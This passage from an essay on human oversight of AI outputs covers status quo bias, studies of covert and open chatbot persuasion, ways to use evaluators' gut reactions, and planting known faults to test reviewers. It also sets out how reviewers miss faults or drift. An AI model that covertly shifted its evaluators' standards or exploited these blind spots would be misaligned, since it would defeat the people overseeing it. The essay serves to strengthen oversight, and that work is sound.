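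There is often a good reason to think that the current level of something is about right. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may have made the human heart about the right size for the body, and that switching the United States to metric units might cost more than it is worth. An evaluator's standard can be defended in a similar way if a developer set it by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms. The developer then has a reason to think that a change in either direction would make things worse. There is no such reason if the evaluators simply drifted into their standard.

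Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, which takes the drawbacks of change into account. Suppose poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were originally. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord take that as a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

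Suppose a run of horrifying outputs makes a company's evaluators quick to object to everything, so the company trains them to be more tolerant. When the horrifying outputs stop, the evaluators are more tolerant than they were at first. If the company sees no reason to undo the training, perhaps the evaluators were too strict to begin with.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of answering the reversal test's challenge and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational, and that a preference for existing things of value may justify it. For example, a person may reasonably refuse to swap an old friend for a slightly more agreeable one. This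 defence is harder to apply to an evaluator's threshold for objecting, because few people value a threshold for its own sake.

Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that the emotional inclinations behind status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value. Kass similarly claims that repugnance contains wisdom. Bostrom and Ord had already pointed out that evolution adapted people to an environment very different from the present one.

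The reversal test can show that people have no good reason to think the present standard is best, but it doesn't show which direction would be an improvement. The company would still have to find out what flattery does to its users.

### Can AI outputs change people's standards?

It would be especially worrying if the system that evaluators were judging had changed their standards. Researchers have mostly studied how AI influences social and political opinions, so their results are only indirect evidence about its effect on evaluators' standards.

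An early experiment suggested that a model can influence people who are busy with something else. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and shifted their answers in a survey afterwards.

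Newer models are very persuasive when they argue openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters across four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Its advantage seems to come from giving people more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Evaluators often read long, information-heavy answers, though these usually aren't meant to change the evaluators' standards.

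An AI may also make people less sure of their views without giving them new ones. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI could reduce people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that they could increase it. If evaluators respond the same way, a model that defends its answer could make them doubt their objections without convincing them that the answer is good.

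Chatbots seem to persuade people much less when they have to work their arguments into ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people who had already been using a chatbot for four weeks. For some, the chatbot then argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

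Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted views by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The 0.034 shift, measured on a more detailed scale, was only just distinguishable from zero.

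The effect was small partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it do so. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The persuasion was also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

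People who received the covert persuasion were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them. The difference was about 0.13 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from this group would rate the chatbot as more biased or persuasive than someone from the ordinary chatbot group would only about 54% of the time. This difference was detectable across about 2,000 people, but one person's rating is nearly useless for telling whether their chatbot is biased. The covert persuasion group was also a little less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it, but trusted it about as much as the other group did.

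These results fit the lack of evidence for mass persuasion outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) contrasts this lack of evidence with the strong effects found in studies. But Velez and colleagues tested only one political issue and one deliberately restrained set of instructions, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive information.

Evaluators are also in a different position from ordinary users. A chatbot can mention basic income only when the subject comes up, but an evaluator who judges its tone encounters that tone in every reply. Even without any attempt at persuasion, this repetition could change what she considers normal. To measure this, researchers could randomly assign evaluators to different models for eight weeks, then have them judge the same outputs. A difference between the groups would show that the models had changed the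 evaluators' standards, but not which group's standards were better.

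## How can gut reactions be used as a check?

Suppose one of five evaluators feels that a chatbot's reply is wrong but can't say why. The developer could treat her objection as a veto, count it as one vote in five, or have someone investigate. The best choice depends on how rare bad outputs are and how much harm missing one would do.

### Veto, vote or investigation

Suppose five evaluators react independently to 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are bad. Like the evaluator in the opening section, each feels aversion to 60% of the bad outputs and 5% of the acceptable ones. Under the vote rule, three objections block an output. Under the investigation rule, any objection sends the output to a specialist, who blocks 90% of the bad outputs she sees and 2% of the acceptable ones.

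| Rule | Bad outputs missed | Acceptable outputs blocked | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1 | 2,240 | 0 |
| Vote | 32 | 11 | 0 |
| Investigation | 11 | 45 | 2,339 |

If investigating an output is a tenth as bad as wrongly blocking one, voting does the least harm overall when a miss is less than about 13 times as bad as a wrongful block. Investigation does the least harm between about 13 and 200 times, and the veto does the least above that. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were bad, both thresholds would be roughly ten times as high, because the evaluators would raise as many false alarms but catch only a tenth as many bad outputs.

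A veto therefore makes sense when missing a harmful action would be catastrophic. But a developer can often get much of the same protection, with fewer drawbacks, by pausing the action until someone has investigated. For example, an agent's request to delete a hospital's old records can wait a day, but a pause is more dangerous if the agent wants to disconnect a server that is under attack.

Real evaluators share blind spots, such as a liking for flattery, so a veto would miss more than one bad output in 100.

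An investigation can dismiss an objection that was right, as a study of breast screening shows. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) followed 106,093 Dutch mammograms, each read by two radiographers (who take the images) and two radiologists. The radiographers flagged 713 that the radiologists had passed. Two radiologists then looked again, knowing what the radiographers had seen, and referred 122 of the women for tests, which found 36 cancers. Of the 591 women they did not refer, 28 turned out to have cancer, about six times the average rate among women screened. An AI developer should therefore keep evaluators' dismissed objections on file and look at them again if similar ones arrive.

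Most investigations prompted by a gut reaction will find nothing. For example, Robinson and Johnston (2024, *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*) reviewed 815 cases in which two readers had disagreed. Discussion of these cases led to 312 recalls, which found 40 cancers, about one for every 20 disagreements.

When doctors act directly on a gut feeling, it may do little good. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) reports that clinicians felt something was wrong with 20% of 8,377 children with coughs and respiratory infections. They were more likely to give these children antibiotics than others with similar symptoms, although the feeling didn't help predict hospital admission once symptoms were taken into account. Perhaps the antibiotics kept some of these children out of hospital. If not, the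 clinicians prescribed drugs when a second examination would have been enough.

Someone who investigates an unexplained objection also needs to ask what could be wrong with this particular output and find a test that would reveal it, rather than just look again. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left hidden defects. Some of those who missed a defect had run only generic checks, and others had misread evidence of it.

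### Collecting the reaction

Developers can also make reactions more useful by changing how they collect them. Researchers have tested some ways of doing this, mostly on people who were not overseeing AI, while others are only proposals:

| Practice | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Recording the reaction before showing metrics | Court decisions with and without a risk score |
| Hiding the source | Readers of labelled and unlabelled texts |
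| Noting the strength of the reaction | Repeated comparisons of chatbot answers |
| Asking for reasons afterwards | AI models told only that an answer was wrong |
| Adding a second evaluator | Breast screening |
| Rotating experienced evaluators | None on AI reviewers |
| Re-rating old outputs | Retests over days, not months |
| Varying how warnings look | Computer and phone warnings |
| Planting known faults | Visual search |

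**Testers can record their reactions before they see metrics.** A tester who already knows that users loved an update may decide her unease isn't worth mentioning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score made their decisions no more accurate, because people anchored on the number. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation.

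Dated records of testers' hunches would also cover updates that turned out fine, which public reviews of failures leave out. OpenAI has promised to act on testers' impressions even when metrics look good, and these records would help it learn how much weight to give those impressions. But people may defend a view because they wrote it down, so the form should let them add a later judgement without erasing the earlier one.

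Evaluators who don't know whether a person or a machine wrote a text can't mark it down for that. The studies of labelled texts suggest that hiding the source removes a real bias, but frequent chatbot users may recognise machine prose anyway. Developers can also hide which of two versions they hope to launch. But the source is sometimes relevant. For example, someone approving an agent's command should know if the idea came from an untrusted web page.

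If evaluators rate how strongly they react, a developer can notice when one of them is far more alarmed than the rest, like the pharmacist who recognised a dangerous combination of medicines. In the three-day retest, people seemed more likely to repeat strong preferences than slight ones. But people use scales differently, and an evaluator who learns that only extreme ratings get attention will start giving more of them. Strength ratings are better for deciding which objections to investigate first than for deciding which objections are right.

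An evaluator's calm is harder to interpret than alarm. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who missed defects were often highly confident. Yet *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a small emergency department study, found that doctors' sense of reassurance helped rule out serious bacterial infections, while their sense of alarm did not significantly predict them. Developers could record both feelings and check which is informative for their task.

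Asking evaluators to explain a gut reaction after they report it gives an investigator somewhere to start. In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advises organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI's decision, and why. But if evaluators have to give a reason, some will keep quiet about feelings they can't explain, and others will invent one, as participants did in the choice blindness experiments.

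The form should therefore record the evaluator's reaction first and accept "I don't know" as a reason. Unexplained objections had some value in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, where AI models fixed more faults when told only that an answer was wrong. The neonatal nurses could name their cues once researchers went through particular incidents with them, so "When did it start to bother you?" may be a better question than "What is wrong with it?" If unexplained objections turn out to be right much less often than explained ones, the developer can give them less attention.

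One option is to add fresh evaluators and rotate experienced ones. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that a second radiologist read without knowing the first one's verdict. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. However, the second readers were no fresher than the first, so the gain came from another independent opinion.

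There is less evidence that newcomers have better instincts. According to the University of Oxford, the less experienced doctors in the Belgian study of sick children reported gut feelings more often, but their feelings were about as diagnostic as those of senior colleagues. Turnbull and colleagues found that experienced clinicians had the feeling more often, so newcomers may not have more gut feelings in general.

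Yu and colleagues suggest rotating code reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the agents' changes, and checking long runs of approvals by a single reviewer, but they tested neither idea. Rotation might interrupt habituation, but it could also keep reviewers from learning, and a company that replaced all its reviewers every month would have no experts. A company could instead have newcomers judge a sample of the changes that experienced reviewers approved, then have both groups discuss their disagreements.

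A developer can have an evaluator re-rate old outputs. Because the outputs haven't changed, any change in her ratings must come from her or her working conditions. People waver, so the developer should look for changes that mostly go one way. Suppose she objects to 30 of 100 old outputs in January and 15 in June, having dropped 20 objections and added 5. The test statistic is (20 − 5)/√(20 + 5) = 3, and random wavering would produce an imbalance that large less than once in 300 tries.

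The evaluator may remember her earlier answers, however, and seeing the same faults repeatedly could itself dull her reaction. The developer can reduce both problems by dividing the old outputs into batches and reusing each batch only once. The outputs also go out of date because they contain the faults of old models. Nobody seems to have used this method to track AI evaluators over many months.

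Changing the colour or layout of permission prompts should slow the decline in users' attention, as varying the look of warnings did in Vance and colleagues' experiments. But if the appearance changes at random, users can't learn that a red prompt means serious danger. The approach also needs to be tested on agents' permission prompts.

### Planting known faults

Airports check their baggage screeners by planting fake threats. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if they miss too many of these fakes. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of them.

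But screeners also rated 34% of the images as unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide it. Screeners could therefore learn to recognise fakes instead of threats. Evaluators of AI could likewise learn to recognise the style of planted faults, instead of real faults, if one model wrote them all in the same style.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a T among Ls, and a real T appeared in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed 50 planted Ts, with feedback, into 250 ordinary displays, students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, people looked for both T and O, and they improved mainly at finding whichever letter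 the researchers had planted more often. By analogy, planting insults may do little to help evaluators notice dangerous medical advice.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the hit rate, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

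Planting faults to test reviewers is still mainly a proposal in AI oversight. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted fault could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

Suppose a developer plants 40 faults in a reviewer's work in January and 40 equally difficult ones in June. She catches 30 and then 18, so her hit rate falls from 75% to 45%. Over the two months she caught 48 of 80, or 60%. If that had been her true hit rate all along, the standard error of the difference between the months would be about 0.11, and the fall of 0.30 would be 2.7 standard errors:

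$$z = \frac{0.75 - 0.45}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 \times \left(\frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{40}\right)}} \approx 2.7$$

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about one time in 160. But the size of the decline is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 50 percentage points.

Ten faults a month would be too few. If she caught eight and then five, her hit rate would again fall by 30 points, but *z* would be only 1.4, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six. The developer would fail to detect a real fall from 75% to 45% roughly three times in four with ten faults a month, and about one time in five with 40. Even with 40, a company that tested 20 reviewers whose hit rates hadn't changed would have about a 12% chance of finding at least one difference as large as hers.

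The developer also needs her false-alarm rate for both months, to tell a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity.

Planting faults also raises the apparent base rate of bad outputs. Suppose the reviewer reads 1,000 real outputs a month, of which 10 are bad. Adding 40 planted faults raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 4.8%. Becker and colleagues think their planted targets worked mainly by making targets seem more common, so planted faults may make the reviewer more alert. Her hit rate would then overstate what she would catch if the planting stopped. The developer should plant the same share of faults in both months, because a change in the base rate could otherwise explain the fall.

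Since 40 of the 50 faults are planted, she may also treat a real one as another drill. If the company punishes misses, she has a reason to object to everything. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for other purposes.

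### Slower judgement and automated checks

Some researchers want evaluators to spend longer on each judgement. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts, highlight the words that mattered to them and say how their own background had shaped their reaction. The crowdworkers deliberated more slowly, considered other points of view and sometimes changed their minds. Such explanations could help developers distinguish an evaluator who recognises a coded insult from one who dislikes the topic.

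The method is slow, though. A session took 32 minutes on average for two rounds of judging, including preparation, whereas the evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* took about 48 seconds per item. It was also emotionally demanding because it asked people to reveal personal experiences. The study was qualitative and did not test whether the slower judgements were more accurate.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of reflection in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*. Participants wrote guidelines for how an AI should answer a controversial or risky request, first after ranking or rating four sample answers, and again after exploring the assumptions that lead to different answers. Participants said that exploring the assumptions helped them see choices that were hidden in the answers. But the whole study had only 15 participants across three subject areas, and everyone used the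 new method second, so any improvement could have come from trying again.

Reflection may be more useful for judging disputed outputs and writing rules than for routine labeling. It can also lead people to abandon a sound reaction, so the original reaction should stay on record.

The case for giving routine checks to software is stronger. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, far more than the human testers did. Software doesn't get bored, and people could save their attention for decisions that need judgement.

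But someone who reviews everything the software lets through will have a harder job. If 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and the software blocks 89 of them, only about one in 900 of the rest will be dangerous. The dangerous commands that remain may also be the hardest to recognise. It would be better for people to review the cases the software is unsure about and a random sample of those it passed. The random sample matters because a classifier trained on people's labels can learn to miss what they miss, and it will be confident that some dangerous commands are safe.

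### Is awareness enough?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. Langer, Lazar and Baum explain that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, and be able to override or stop the system. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most ordinary chatbots and coding agents are not high-risk under the Act.

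Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. Levari and colleagues' warnings did not stop people from widening their idea of blue, and the people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments accepted wrong answers even though they knew the AI made mistakes. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 users realised only afterwards that they had accepted plausible outputs without checking them properly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes inconsistent benefits even from training overseers or showing them how confident the AI is.

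Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight in terms of signal detection. Their analysis suggests that telling people they trust AI too much may make them object more readily without making them better at distinguishing wrong outputs from right ones. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching errors also depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer can identify them.

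Langer and colleagues say the standards for testing compliance are still in development. A standard could require overseers to catch a minimum share of planted faults without rejecting too many acceptable outputs. An overseer who had passed a course on automation bias could still fail that test.
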